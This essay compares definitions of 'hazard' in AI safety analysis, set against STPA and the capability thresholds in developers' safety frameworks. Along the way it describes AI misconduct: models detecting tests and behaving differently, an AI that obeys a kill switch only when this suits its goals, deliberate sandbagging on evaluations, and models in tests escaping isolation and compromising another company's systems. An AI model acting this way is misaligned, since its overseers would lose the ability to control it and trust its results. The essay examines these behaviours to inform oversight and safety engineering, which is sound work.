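Some hazards fit none of the rows, such as distribution shift, which is a change in the surroundings, and goal misspecification, which is a flaw in the design. Several authors use "hazard" in ways that fit more than one row. Khlaaf, for instance, defines hazards as "conditions" but gives biased text as an example.

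Deception appears in almost every row, depending on the author. Hendrycks and colleagues give it as an example of a hazardous capability and also list it with adversaries as an abstract hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as something a system often has an incentive to do, which makes it a tendency. Feakins and colleagues call deceptive alignment an event. An analyst who uses the state sense could describe the hazard as staff relying on a false report from the model.

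Each version needs different evidence. Developers can test for the capability by asking a model to mislead someone. To find out whether it would do so unasked, they have to watch it in situations where deception would benefit it, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual. Hendrycks and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when an experimenter was monitoring them, "play dead", and act differently afterwards. To find out whether staff are relying on a false report today, the company needs a record of the model's actions from a source other than the model.

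## What an analysis loses when hazards are sources

A company may test whether its model can mislead people and then mark "deception" as dealt with on its list of hazards, without knowing whether its staff are relying on a false report today. Critics with a background in safety engineering think AI safety authors encourage this mistake through the words they choose and where they look for danger.

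Khlaaf wants authors to distinguish "hazard", "risk" and "threat", and defines a threat as an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "threat" to mean a hazard with intent.

Security specialists use threat modelling to protect a system from the people around it, and safety specialists use hazard analysis to prevent the system from harming people. A company that does only threat modelling is likely to think harder about someone stealing its AI model than about a paying customer using it against strangers.

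Khlaaf finds the same problem with "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, and they learn little from this about whether their staff would notice an attack. A customer who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its model may believe it has done both kinds of testing.

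Khlaaf does not use the term strictly either, and accepts that specialists can treat a threat as a type of hazard. The sample entries in Khlaaf's risk assessment also differ in kind. One is an invalid number that reaches the speed limit in a self-driving car's planning software, and another is data labellers' exposure to hateful material. Leveson and Thomas would call the invalid number a possible cause, and the car accelerating out of control the hazard. Khlaaf's criticism is therefore a good argument for consistency, but not specifically for the state sense.

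Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for the state sense. The paper adopts Leveson's definition and advises developers to look for hazards in the whole system rather than in its components. One example is software that predicts crime. Its developers may remove a bias from the predictions, but police officers still decide how to act on them. If officers patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there, and developers may train the next version on those arrests. An analyst who studies only the model may find nothing wrong, but one who also studies the police and the source of the data can identify a hazard, such as patrols returning to a neighbourhood because of earlier patrols rather than because of crime.

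Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the same criticism to the first full International AI Safety Report. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the people. If the company that rents out a model drew its system boundary this way, it would exclude the staff who review accounts. It then could not list the hazard that an account still gets help after staff have evidence of a break-in.

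Together, these criticisms suggest an argument with three premises:

- Analysts can check a short list of hazards derived from losses for gaps, but cannot check an open list of sources.
- Sorting dangers by source splits up a single dangerous state, and misses losses in which nothing failed and nobody meant harm.
- A source has no link to a loss until somebody adds one.

### Checking a list for gaps

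The International AI Safety Report groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI. Dobbe complains that the report does not discuss whether its lists are complete or explain how their items were chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues are more open about their five abstract hazards, writing that these "do not enumerate all possible hazards" and mentioning turbulence as one they left out. But a reader cannot tell what else is missing, because there is no criterion for when such a list is complete.

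A list of hazards derived from losses has a stopping point. Stakeholders agree on the losses, and analysts link every hazard to at least one of them. Suppose the company names two losses, a break-in to outsiders' computers and a leak of its customers' data, but all four hazards it lists link to the break-in. Readers can see that the analysis hasn't covered the leak.

This check reveals a loss with no hazards, but not a loss that has one hazard and needs two, or a loss that nobody wrote down. Leveson concedes that no tool finds hazards for the analyst. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, who use her methods in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also know of no technique that guarantees finding every hazard.

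Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, make a more modest claim for STPA after applying it to three AI systems. They think it cannot force an analyst to be exhaustive, but that it makes omissions visible and open to challenge. One of their own analyses has such an omission. It covers a text-to-image system that artists use to draw storyboards for videos, and it lists six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysis links the hazard that someone spreads false or harmful content to the losses of quality and reputation, but it lists no loss for a person whom a false image defames. A reader can notice this quickly because the list has only six entries and the hazard has to link to a loss on it.

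Listing sources can be systematic too. Wisakanto and colleagues, for instance, divide a system into four aspects and work through each. But their list is complete only if no other sources exist, whereas a list of losses is complete when the stakeholders agree that it is. An outsider can therefore audit the list of losses more easily, though the hazards derived from it may be no more complete.

### One dangerous state, several sources

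Suppose the company's service supplies working attack code to someone whose identity nobody has checked. This could happen because a criminal lied to get past the filter, or because the filter crashed. It could also happen because the developers specified a filter that blocks only complete attack programs, and the criminal asked for the program in pieces.

Under the International AI Safety Report's headings, the lie belongs to malicious use and the crash to malfunctions. The third case fits badly because the filter did exactly what its developers specified. An analyst would probably put it under malicious use, since a criminal sent the requests, and then look for better ways to catch criminals, which could leave the fault in the specification unfixed. An analyst who starts from the hazardous state has a reason to look for every way the system could enter it.

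The third case is not unusual. Leveson argues that errors in software requirements now cause most software-related losses, such as that of the Mars Polar Lander.

Khlaaf makes a similar point about alignment, treating it as a kind of system requirement because it states what people want a system to do. A self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement would do what its designers wanted but could still push a motorcyclist off the road.

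Real accidents are also hard to sort by source. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the automation against the manufacturer's guidance. It also found that the system was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry. The driver misused the car without malice, and the car did not malfunction. An analysis using the state sense needs only one entry, such as "the car drives itself in conditions it cannot handle while nobody is watching the road".

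The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase "unintended harm" for malfunctions, and Dobbe asks whose intentions it refers to. A user may have no way to foresee a malfunction, but developers can foresee it once they know that kind of malfunction occurs. Calling the harm unintended could shift responsibility onto the user. The definition of a hazard as a system state does not refer to anyone's intentions, so the analyst has to decide separately who must prevent the hazard.

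In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. The Dutch Data Protection Agency concluded that officials had used a risk-classification system, and Dobbe reports that its algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The International AI Safety Report counts bias among malfunctions, so an analyst might treat the case as a malfunction and try to correct the model. Even an unbiased model would have flagged some innocent families, since no classifier is perfect. Dobbe would include the effects of a wrong classification on families' money and health in the analysis. Analysts could then derive a constraint against condemning a family without justification and ask how families could contest a decision.

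The case against sorting hazards by source is strong, but lists of sources still help people think of causes. Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of features of AI that can undermine human control, such as a model's awareness of its situation or the speed at which it works. They suggest that analysts use the table for prompts after naming their hazards. Leveson also lists causes that recur in many accidents, including complacency, production pressure and poor management of change, and these are in effect sources.

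Khlaaf and colleagues drew up a list of "hazard sources" for language models, including application, system design, and regulatory and legal oversight. Khlaaf later judged these sources too general to identify hazards systematically, but still recommends them as a preliminary breakdown and keeps a column for them in the risk assessment form.

An analyst who treats hazards as sources can still account for losses that occur without failures. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, have a category for hazards in which a system succeeds at something people do not want. A list of sources can also help a company divide up the work, because the people who check customers' identities rarely repair filters. A problem arises when the company has only this list and nobody is responsible for the system state that all the sources can produce.

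### Linking a source to a loss

Khlaaf holds that hazards are by definition linked to harms or losses that stakeholders identify. Khlaaf also criticises attempts to collect every possible harm from language models. Such collections do not show how a harm applies to a particular use, what its consequences are, how probable it is, or how to find it in a given system.

The ability to write convincing falsehoods, for example, is a hazard in the source sense. It might be used for fraud, for an election campaign based on lies, or for writing a novel. An analyst who records only the ability has not decided which of these to prevent. The handbook's format requires the analyst to name the loss as part of each hazard.

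An analyst who starts from a source can link it to a loss by describing a pathway. For the company, a possible pathway is that the model finds a flaw, a customer gets working attack code and uses it on a server whose owner has not repaired the flaw, and a break-in follows. This method works well, and it has an advantage over stating a hazard alone. The pathway shows what else has to happen, including steps outside the company's control, so the analyst can judge how likely the whole sequence is.

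The second step of this pathway is also very close to the company's hazard in the state sense. An analyst who draws pathways in enough detail will often write down hazardous states without calling them that. But a single state can cover many pathways, which is why Barrett and colleagues work backwards from hazards to causes. Following Leveson and Thomas, they think this keeps an analysis from growing too large to manage.

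How much work this saves depends on how many routes pass through the same states. With eight sources and six losses, an analyst has 48 pairs to consider. If every route passes through one hazardous state, there are only 14 links, eight into the state and six out of it. With four hazardous states, there could be 32 links in and 24 out, for a total of 56. Using states therefore saves work only if there are very few of them or each source leads to only a few. Some routes may also bypass every state on the list, as in Ladkin's model, and a pathway drawn from the source might reveal one of these routes.

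### Thirteen hazards under the handbook's criteria

The five abstract hazards of Hendrycks and colleagues and the eight speculative hazards of Hendrycks and Mazeika are a good test of how much the choice of definition matters. Neither list was meant for STPA, so an entry that fails the handbook's criteria is not a mistake. The criteria require a system state that leads to a loss in some worst case and that people want to prevent. Whether an entry meets the criteria depends on the system boundary, so the table gives results for both the company and a whole society.

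| Listed hazard | Boundary around the company | Boundary around a society |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Gap in knowledge | Gap in knowledge |
| Unknown unknowns | Gap in knowledge | Gap in knowledge |
| Emergence | Cause | Cause |
| Long tails | Mostly environmental conditions | Partly causes, such as a market crash |
| Adversaries and deception | Environmental condition if a customer attacks, cause if the model deceives | Cause, unless the attacker is foreign |
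| Weaponization | Environmental condition | Hazard, if a group holds an AI weapon that nobody can stop |
| Enfeeblement | Condition outside the boundary | Hazard or loss |
| Eroded epistemics | Condition outside the boundary | Hazard or loss |
| Proxy misspecification | Cause | Cause |
| Value lock-in | Condition outside the boundary | Hazard or loss |
| Emergent functionality | Cause | Cause |
| Deception | Cause | Cause |
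| Power-seeking | Cause | Cause |

None of the thirteen is a hazard for the company as it stands. "Unknown unknowns" is the furthest from being one, because nobody can describe the condition. Inverting the entry gives the constraint that there must be no hazards nobody has thought of, but staff could never confirm that they had met it. An analyst can still use the entry as a reminder to look again.

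Most of the causes have a corresponding hazardous state. For emergent functionality, the state is that the safeguards do not match the model's abilities, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* already treats as a hazard. For proxy misspecification, it might be that a system keeps pursuing an objective after staff have found it to be wrong. For power-seeking, it might be that a system holds permissions that nobody can withdraw. This last state could also arise without power-seeking, for example if the only employee with the password left the company. An analyst who listed only power-seeking would miss that case.

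Widening the system's boundary to a whole society moves domestic criminals from the environment into the system, because a society includes its criminals and has police to deal with them. Conditions that no single company controls, such as how much people depend on machines, also become states of the system.

Enfeeblement is the hardest to classify. Complete dependence on machines is a condition of society, and it could lead to deaths in a bad enough environment, for example if the machines stopped working. But it is unclear whether it is a state to prevent, because societies delegate on purpose. Few city dwellers could grow their own food, and hardly anyone calls that a hazard. Delegation is part of how a society normally works, as flight is for an aircraft.

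The analyst therefore needs to define the state more narrowly. Suppose AI runs a city's water supply and the reservoirs hold enough treated water for three days. The city can survive a breakdown if engineers could take over by hand within two days. If they lose practice and would need ten days, the city is in a hazardous state, even though the taps still work. The hazard is that people could not resume an essential service before its reserves ran out. Officials could measure this with a drill, unlike "enfeeblement".

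This hazard does not cover everything Hendrycks and Mazeika have in mind. For anyone who values self-government for its own sake, enfeeblement is already a loss, even if the machines never fail. Stakeholders who share this view should list the end of self-government as a loss and look for the hazards that could lead to it.

The same disagreement arises over loss of control. Barrett and colleagues report that most authors treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, but that Gomez regards losing control of an AI as a psychological harm whatever happens next. Both views fit Leveson's scheme, since it lets stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. But two analysts who have not settled the question will classify loss of control differently, one as a hazard and the other as a loss.

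The choice of definition also affects which remedies come to mind. For enfeeblement, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest research on clarifying human values, on models that make better moral decisions, and on models that avoid gaining power. All three change the AI. Defining the hazard as a system state would add drills, larger reserves and a minimum number of trained engineers. Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing for AI researchers, though, and largely left policy work aside.

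Leveson advises drawing the system boundary around what somebody can control, but a society has no designer. A city council can order a drill at the waterworks, whereas nobody has comparable control over value lock-in, which could involve every government at once. For a danger like that, an analyst can write a well-formed hazard and still have no one to make responsible for controlling it.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

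Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether the steps of STPA carry over to AI and what they give an analyst. They chose three systems that differ in their type of model and in how people use them:

| System | Type of model | Role of people | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies | Linear regression | Clinicians make the final decision | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
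| Insulin dosing for an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions | None in routine dosing | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Images for storyboards | Text-to-image generator | Artists use it as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed them. The team drew three boundaries for each system, such as one around data collection and one around use. They made a control diagram for each boundary, nine in total, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.

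One hazard in the sepsis analysis is that a clinician misdiagnoses the baby. The team points out that an audit of the warning model alone could miss this hazard even if the model's accuracy were acceptable, because the danger lies in how a clinician reads an imperfect warning. The diagrams also showed that a component's role can change. The software advises doctors when the hospital lets them ignore its warning, but in effect controls the treatment when the hospital requires them to follow it.

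The causes the team found included missing lines of communication. Developers of image generators often use data that another group collected, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. The team also found a type of cause it considers particular to AI, in which updates, retraining or wider use change what a model can do faster than people adapt the safeguards.

These findings are useful, but it is hard to credit them to the state definition. The paper's introduction calls hazards "potential sources of harm", its summary of STPA calls them states that could be a potential source of harm, and its guideline for practitioners gives Leveson's definition. Some of the listed hazards also may not meet the handbook's criteria. One is that the system produces a model or output that does not meet performance requirements, but a model can slightly miss its accuracy target without hurting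 anyone, or meet the target and still mislead a doctor. Dobbe, one of the paper's authors, warns elsewhere against mistaking reliability for safety, and gives the example of facial recognition that works perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority. Another listed hazard, lack of interpretability, is a property of the model rather than a state of the system.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what another method would have found in the same three systems. The team had earlier used text-to-image models to compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways parts can fail and what follows. They judged that STPA gave more structure and took better account of context, such as how a company organises its work. They compared the two methods as wholes, and they went on to develop one of them.

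Barrett and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement, in which a person sends instructions to a process that contains an AI and receives information back. For each part of this loop, they asked how an advanced AI inside the process could make that part inadequate. Their table starts with a hazard, then gives an instruction that goes wrong, a scenario and the features of AI behind it. In one row, staff try to use a kill switch, but the AI obeys only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. The features behind this scenario are a misspecified objective, the AI's ability to act for itself and its awareness of its situation.

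Other rows list causes on the human side. A controller may be slower than the AI, know less than it, or have come to depend on it because it is so valuable. That dependence would also be an early step towards enfeeblement. The researchers then applied the table to an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

The hazard in the example row is "System safety constraint X not met". The table deliberately leaves X open because it is meant for many systems, and each analyst fills in the constraint. As a result, the table mainly contributes causes, and defining a hazard as a system state adds little until someone has chosen X. The table also covers only the period when a system is in operation, and excludes hostile people, groups of interacting agents and cases in which an AI is the controller. A company worried about criminal customers would need to add them.

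Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other or claim that it is the best. They cite *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* as evidence that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. That result supports using a structured method, but the benefit may not come from STPA's definition of a hazard. An unstructured discussion also lacks STPA's losses, control diagram and systematic search for unsafe instructions, and any of these could account for the difference.

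None of these studies isolates the effect of the definition, and neither do comparisons in other industries. Leveson writes that scientific comparisons of her tools with traditional ones are only beginning. She describes recent work comparing her approach with HAZOP, in which a team goes through a plant's design looking for deviations such as too much flow or too little pressure. HAZOP differs from STPA in nearly every step.

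A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same description of an AI system, the same losses and the same control diagram, but define a hazard as a source of harm for one group and as a system state for the other. They could choose a system that has already had several incidents, withhold the reports, and count how many incidents each group's analysis covered. A third group with no definition would show whether having one helps. If the groups did equally well, most of the benefit of STPA would have to come from its losses, diagrams and searches. An analyst could then keep calling a capability a hazard without losing much, provided the rest of the method stayed in place.

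## Controlling sources and controlling states

In STPA, Leveson's method, the analyst negates each hazard to get a constraint that somebody inside the system boundary must then follow. Calling a capability a hazard causes the most trouble in this step, because negating a source of harm often produces a constraint that nobody can follow, or that nobody would want to.

### Negating an actor and a capability

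Suppose the company that rents out its model lists "malicious actor" as a hazard. Negating that hazard gives the requirement that there be no malicious actors, which the company's engineers and account reviewers cannot bring about. They can close a criminal's account, but the criminal may then open another under a different name. They can work on a narrower requirement, that no malicious actor may hold an account, but this describes who has access to the service, which is a state of the system.

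Negating "the model can find software flaws" gives a rule the company could follow, either by training a model without the ability or by no longer renting out the one it has. But security testers pay for the model because it finds flaws, so the rule would forbid the product, just as negating "aircraft in flight" would forbid flying.

People who use the source sense don't usually negate their hazards, though. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, every product is expected to have some hazards, and the aim is a tolerable level of risk. An assessor who reads "malicious actor" would ask how many there are, what they can reach and how much damage they could do, then look for a practical way to reduce one of these. That can work well, but someone has to do this extra analysis before anyone at the company has an instruction to follow.

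### Safeguards that do not match the model

One hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which the paper labels H-4, mentions the model's capabilities without forbidding them. It is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". The model may be able to do a great deal, as long as the safeguards keep up. The paper derives three constraints from it:

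- **Prevention (SC-4a):** safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- **Return to safety (SC-4b):** if the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this, and then either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover.
- **Recovery (SC-4c):** if losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the harm, and keep the model switched off until someone has validated the safeguards.

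Read literally, "do not match" would also cover safeguards stronger than the model needs. The wording "match or exceed" removes that case, so even here, negating the phrase took a little judgement.

These constraints give people inside the boundary something to do, even when nobody is hostile. The paper describes how upgrading the model behind a coding agent can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring still reflects the old model. The same gap can open slowly as staff grant exceptions to the agent's access limits, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they widen the gap. Someone who started by looking for a malicious actor would have no particular reason to check the monitors on the day of an upgrade.

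Safeguards can also fall behind when an agent works faster than the people and software overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene, which the paper lists as a separate hazard, H-6. According to public accounts that the paper draws on, a person reviews an interaction about 30 minutes after the agent finishes it. An order to stop the agent might therefore arrive after the damage, because an alert sat in a queue or someone had to approve the order first. One constraint for this hazard is to slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight can catch up, which makes sense whether the agent is hostile, mistaken or working perfectly.

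Defining the hazard as mismatched safeguards also has weaknesses. "Match" implies a scale for comparing a filter with an ability, and the paper does not supply one. The paper also takes the developer's point of view, so a break-in at an outside firm would count only through its effect on things like the developer's reputation, revenue or legal standing. The company in the example would have to add the outside firm's loss to the list itself.

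### Twenty entries and five losses

The company also needs a hazard closer to the break-ins. Suppose it chooses "working attack code reaches someone not authorised to test the target". The numbers below are invented to show how this hazard works.

Twenty hostile accounts each make 50 requests a month for attack code, for a total of 1,000 requests, each aimed at a different computer. The filters stop 98% of them, so the service hands over working code 20 times. Each time, the system enters the hazardous state. A quarter of the targeted computers are unpatched, meaning their owners have not installed the fix for the flaw. If the attackers use all the code and it works on every unpatched computer, they break into five computers.

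The disaster researchers' equation gives the same answer. Let the hazard be the 1,000 hostile requests, the exposure the 2% that get past the filters, and the vulnerability the quarter of targets that are unpatched:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5

This calculation also includes the 20 entries, as hazard times exposure, but an assessor who reports only the final figure never writes them down.

Suppose the owners of the target computers patch them faster, so that only a tenth are unpatched. Break-ins from the hostile accounts fall from five a month to two. The number of entries stays at 20 because nothing at the company has changed. If the owners fell behind again, break-ins would return to five a month.

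Honest customers also receive code that they should not have, for example when a security tester types the wrong address or a consultant keeps testing a client's server after the contract has ended. Suppose this happens six times a month. Each delivery is still an entry into the hazardous state, bringing the monthly total to 26. If these customers run the code and a quarter of their targets are unpatched, they cause another 1.5 break-ins a month on average.

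A list headed "malicious actor" leaves out these six deliveries. An assessor could include them in the equation by adding a line for careless customers and multiplying 6 by 0.25, but would first have to think of careless customers. The company's hazard already covers the deliveries.

The table compares some measures, each applied separately to the original numbers. It assumes that stronger filters do not affect the honest customers, whose requests look like ordinary authorised work.

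| Change | Entries a month | Break-ins a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6.5 |
| Filters stop 99% of hostile requests | 16 | 4 |
| Staff close half of the hostile accounts | 16 | 4 |
| Staff close all of the hostile accounts | 6 | 1.5 |
| Only a tenth of targets are unpatched | 26 | 2.6 |
| A check on permission stops half of all deliveries to unauthorised people | 13 | 3.25 |

Stopping every hostile customer would still leave six entries a month. The permission check, which might require proof that the target's owner has agreed to a test, works on both groups. An analyst who starts from the hazard is more likely to think of this check, because the hazard's description includes authorisation and the term "malicious actor" does not.

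The least reliable number in the example is the one-quarter share of targets that are unpatched, because attackers choose their targets. If the hostile customers first searched for unpatched computers, all 20 of their deliveries could end in a break-in, but there would still be 20 entries. So when the company does not know how bad the worst-case attacker is, the count of entries is a steadier guide to its own performance than the count of break-ins.

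### What staff can count

The company could monitor break-ins, hostile accounts or entries. Its aim is to prevent break-ins, but it learns of them late, if at all, because victims may take months to notice and may never find out which model wrote the code. And if faster patching cuts break-ins from five to two, a manager who watches only that figure might wrongly credit the filters.

Break-ins also become less informative as the filters improve. If the filters stopped 99.6% of hostile requests, the service would hand code to hostile customers four times a month. In about 32% of months (0.75⁴), all four targets would already have been patched, so there would be no break-in from these accounts even though the system had entered the hazardous state four times.

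Staff can easily count the hostile accounts they close, but the count is hard to interpret because it rises both when reviewers get better at spotting criminals and when more criminals sign up. A monitor that looks for signs of crime, such as a stolen identity, would not flag the six honest customers.

Counting entries is the most direct approach, but the company cannot tell from a request whether the target's owner has agreed, so it can only estimate the number from a sample. Suppose the service delivers attack code 2,000 times a month, 26 of them to people without permission. If staff pick 200 deliveries at random and ask those customers for the owner's written agreement, they would find 2.6 of the 26 on average, and none in about 6% of months. A larger sample would give a better estimate but take more work and annoy more customers. A sample of any size would miss customers who forge the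 agreement.

Describing a hazard as a state specifies what the company should measure but not how. If that measurement is too expensive, the team can count something cheaper, such as blocked requests, as long as it occasionally checks that the two figures still rise and fall together.

### Who answers for what

In the example, the company controls how many requests become deliveries, and the owners of the target computers control how many deliveries become break-ins. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division of legal responsibility, in which governments would require developers, the services that run models, the businesses that offer them to the public and the users to secure the systems they control. This is close to Leveson's advice to draw the system boundary around what somebody can control.

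Despite this division, the company still has to consider patching. It cannot install repairs on other people's servers, but it can report the flaws its model finds to the software's makers and delay the release of a more capable model until they have had time to act.

Inside a company, responsibility for a state can be harder to assign than responsibility for a source. One team can handle criminals and another can handle software bugs, but keeping safeguards matched to the model involves both the people who upgrade the model and the people who tune the monitors. Each group may assume the other has checked the match. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists this among its loss scenarios as diffusion of responsibility. A company that lists states therefore has to name an owner for each one.

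The same paper looked for such owners in public documents. It combined developers' safety frameworks, other disclosures and enacted regulation into a description of a generic company, then asked who was supposed to take each action and what information they would receive. For four actions it found no named person or team:

- keeping up to date the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
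- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to another, when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents named someone who could allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit was complete, but no one with the matching power to cut back its use. Companies may well have such people without saying so. Limiting the model is one of the two remedies for mismatched safeguards, yet an outsider cannot tell from these documents who would do it.

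### Removing the source

The measures described so far all leave the model's ability in place. In his 1978 paper "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing the source of harm. He wanted engineers to ask whether a plant needed its large stock of dangerous material before they designed equipment to contain it.

In 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant used the chemical only as an intermediate, and storing it was convenient but not essential. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration unit was off, and the equipment for neutralising and burning escaping gas was out of service. An analysis could list any of these failures as a cause of a hazardous release, but none would have mattered if the plant had not stored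 methyl isocyanate.

In the worked example, a model that could not write attack code would prevent all 26 entries, including the honest customers' six, as well as entries by routes that nobody at the company had thought of. Constraints protect only against listed states, and Ladkin's model showed that losses can bypass such a list. Removing a source also protects against states the analysts missed, as long as those states depend on it. This is the best argument for keeping sources in an analysis, and the state sense has no equally good substitute for it.

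Removing a dangerous ability from a model is harder than emptying a tank, partly because a developer cannot easily confirm that the ability is gone, as an engineer can by looking into the tank. The ability to write attack code is also closely tied to the ability to write and repair ordinary programs, so removing the first could damage the second.

Break-ins may also continue, since hostile customers who took their 1,000 requests to another company with similar filters would still break in five times a month. Faster patching reduces break-ins without changing the company's entries, while removing the ability from one company's model reduces its entries to zero but might not reduce the hostile customers' break-ins.

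A company can also keep a dangerous model and restrict who uses it. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. This reduces exposure but does not meet Kletz's standard, because Google still has the model. A withheld model can do harm from inside the company. OpenAI reports that, in internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

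The two schools agree most closely on partial removal. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the source sense, recommend the *principle of least privilege*, under which an agent has only the permissions and power its task requires. For example, an agent without access to payroll records cannot leak them, whatever goes wrong with it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* starts from a hazardous state, H-1, in which an AI system's permissions exceed what its task needs. Its constraint is the same measure, keeping permissions to the minimum and adjusting them as the task proceeds.

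### Measuring an ability before anyone uses it

A company can measure a capability before it has decided who will use the model or for what. During development, staff can test whether the model writes working attack code. They cannot yet observe the state "working attack code reaches someone not authorised to test the target", because the model has no customers.

OpenAI did something like this with a model called Astra. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming model might reach the highest level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, after more tests. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step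 human direction. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards, and it did not have to list every future customer and target first.

OpenAI had prepared in a similar way for biology. It says that in June 2025, as its models approached a lower threshold in that field, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security.

Test results depend on the quality of the tests, however. In its published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early assessments left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently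 was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

A model might also underperform on purpose. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI is still developing tests for this behaviour, called *sandbagging*. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. This matters most when a company relies on a low score to justify weak safeguards.

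Governments have another reason to work with sources, because they can act on some that companies cannot. Police can arrest people who break into computers, a legislature can make software suppliers repair known flaws, and a state can control who obtains dangerous pathogens or the ingredients of nerve agents. "Malicious actor" is a poor entry on the company's list, but finding such people is part of a police force's job. Even then, an instruction to investigate and prosecute is more useful than a requirement that there be no malicious actors, since no police force can ensure that.

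### Capability thresholds and required safeguards

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine the two approaches. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability, which are sources, and pairs those levels with safeguards. The companies do not promise to stay below every level. Broadly, they aim to avoid having the capability without the safeguards, which is a state similar to the mismatched-safeguards hazard.

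In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The same capability can therefore be more dangerous at one company than at another.

| Company | Threshold | Safeguards paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, attempts to break the safeguards, and security against theft of the model |
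| Anthropic | The model could replace scarce specialists in developing novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats |
| OpenAI | "High": the model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | No deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI | "Critical": the model could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |
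| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some dangers | Security and deployment measures |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two more thresholds, and neither is purely a capability. One concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic could cross this threshold without changing a model, by giving it more access. The policy therefore uses the term "capability or usage threshold".

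The other threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier speed and automation was a plausible cause. If effective computing normally grew ninefold in a year, double speed would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Such a speedup is a state of the whole research effort, so no test of a single model could establish it.

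None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The company reserves the policy for catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, and handles other concerns elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold, which Astra reached. Both companies aim their frameworks at very severe harm, so a company that used such a framework as its only list of hazards would overlook the handful of break-ins a month in the example.

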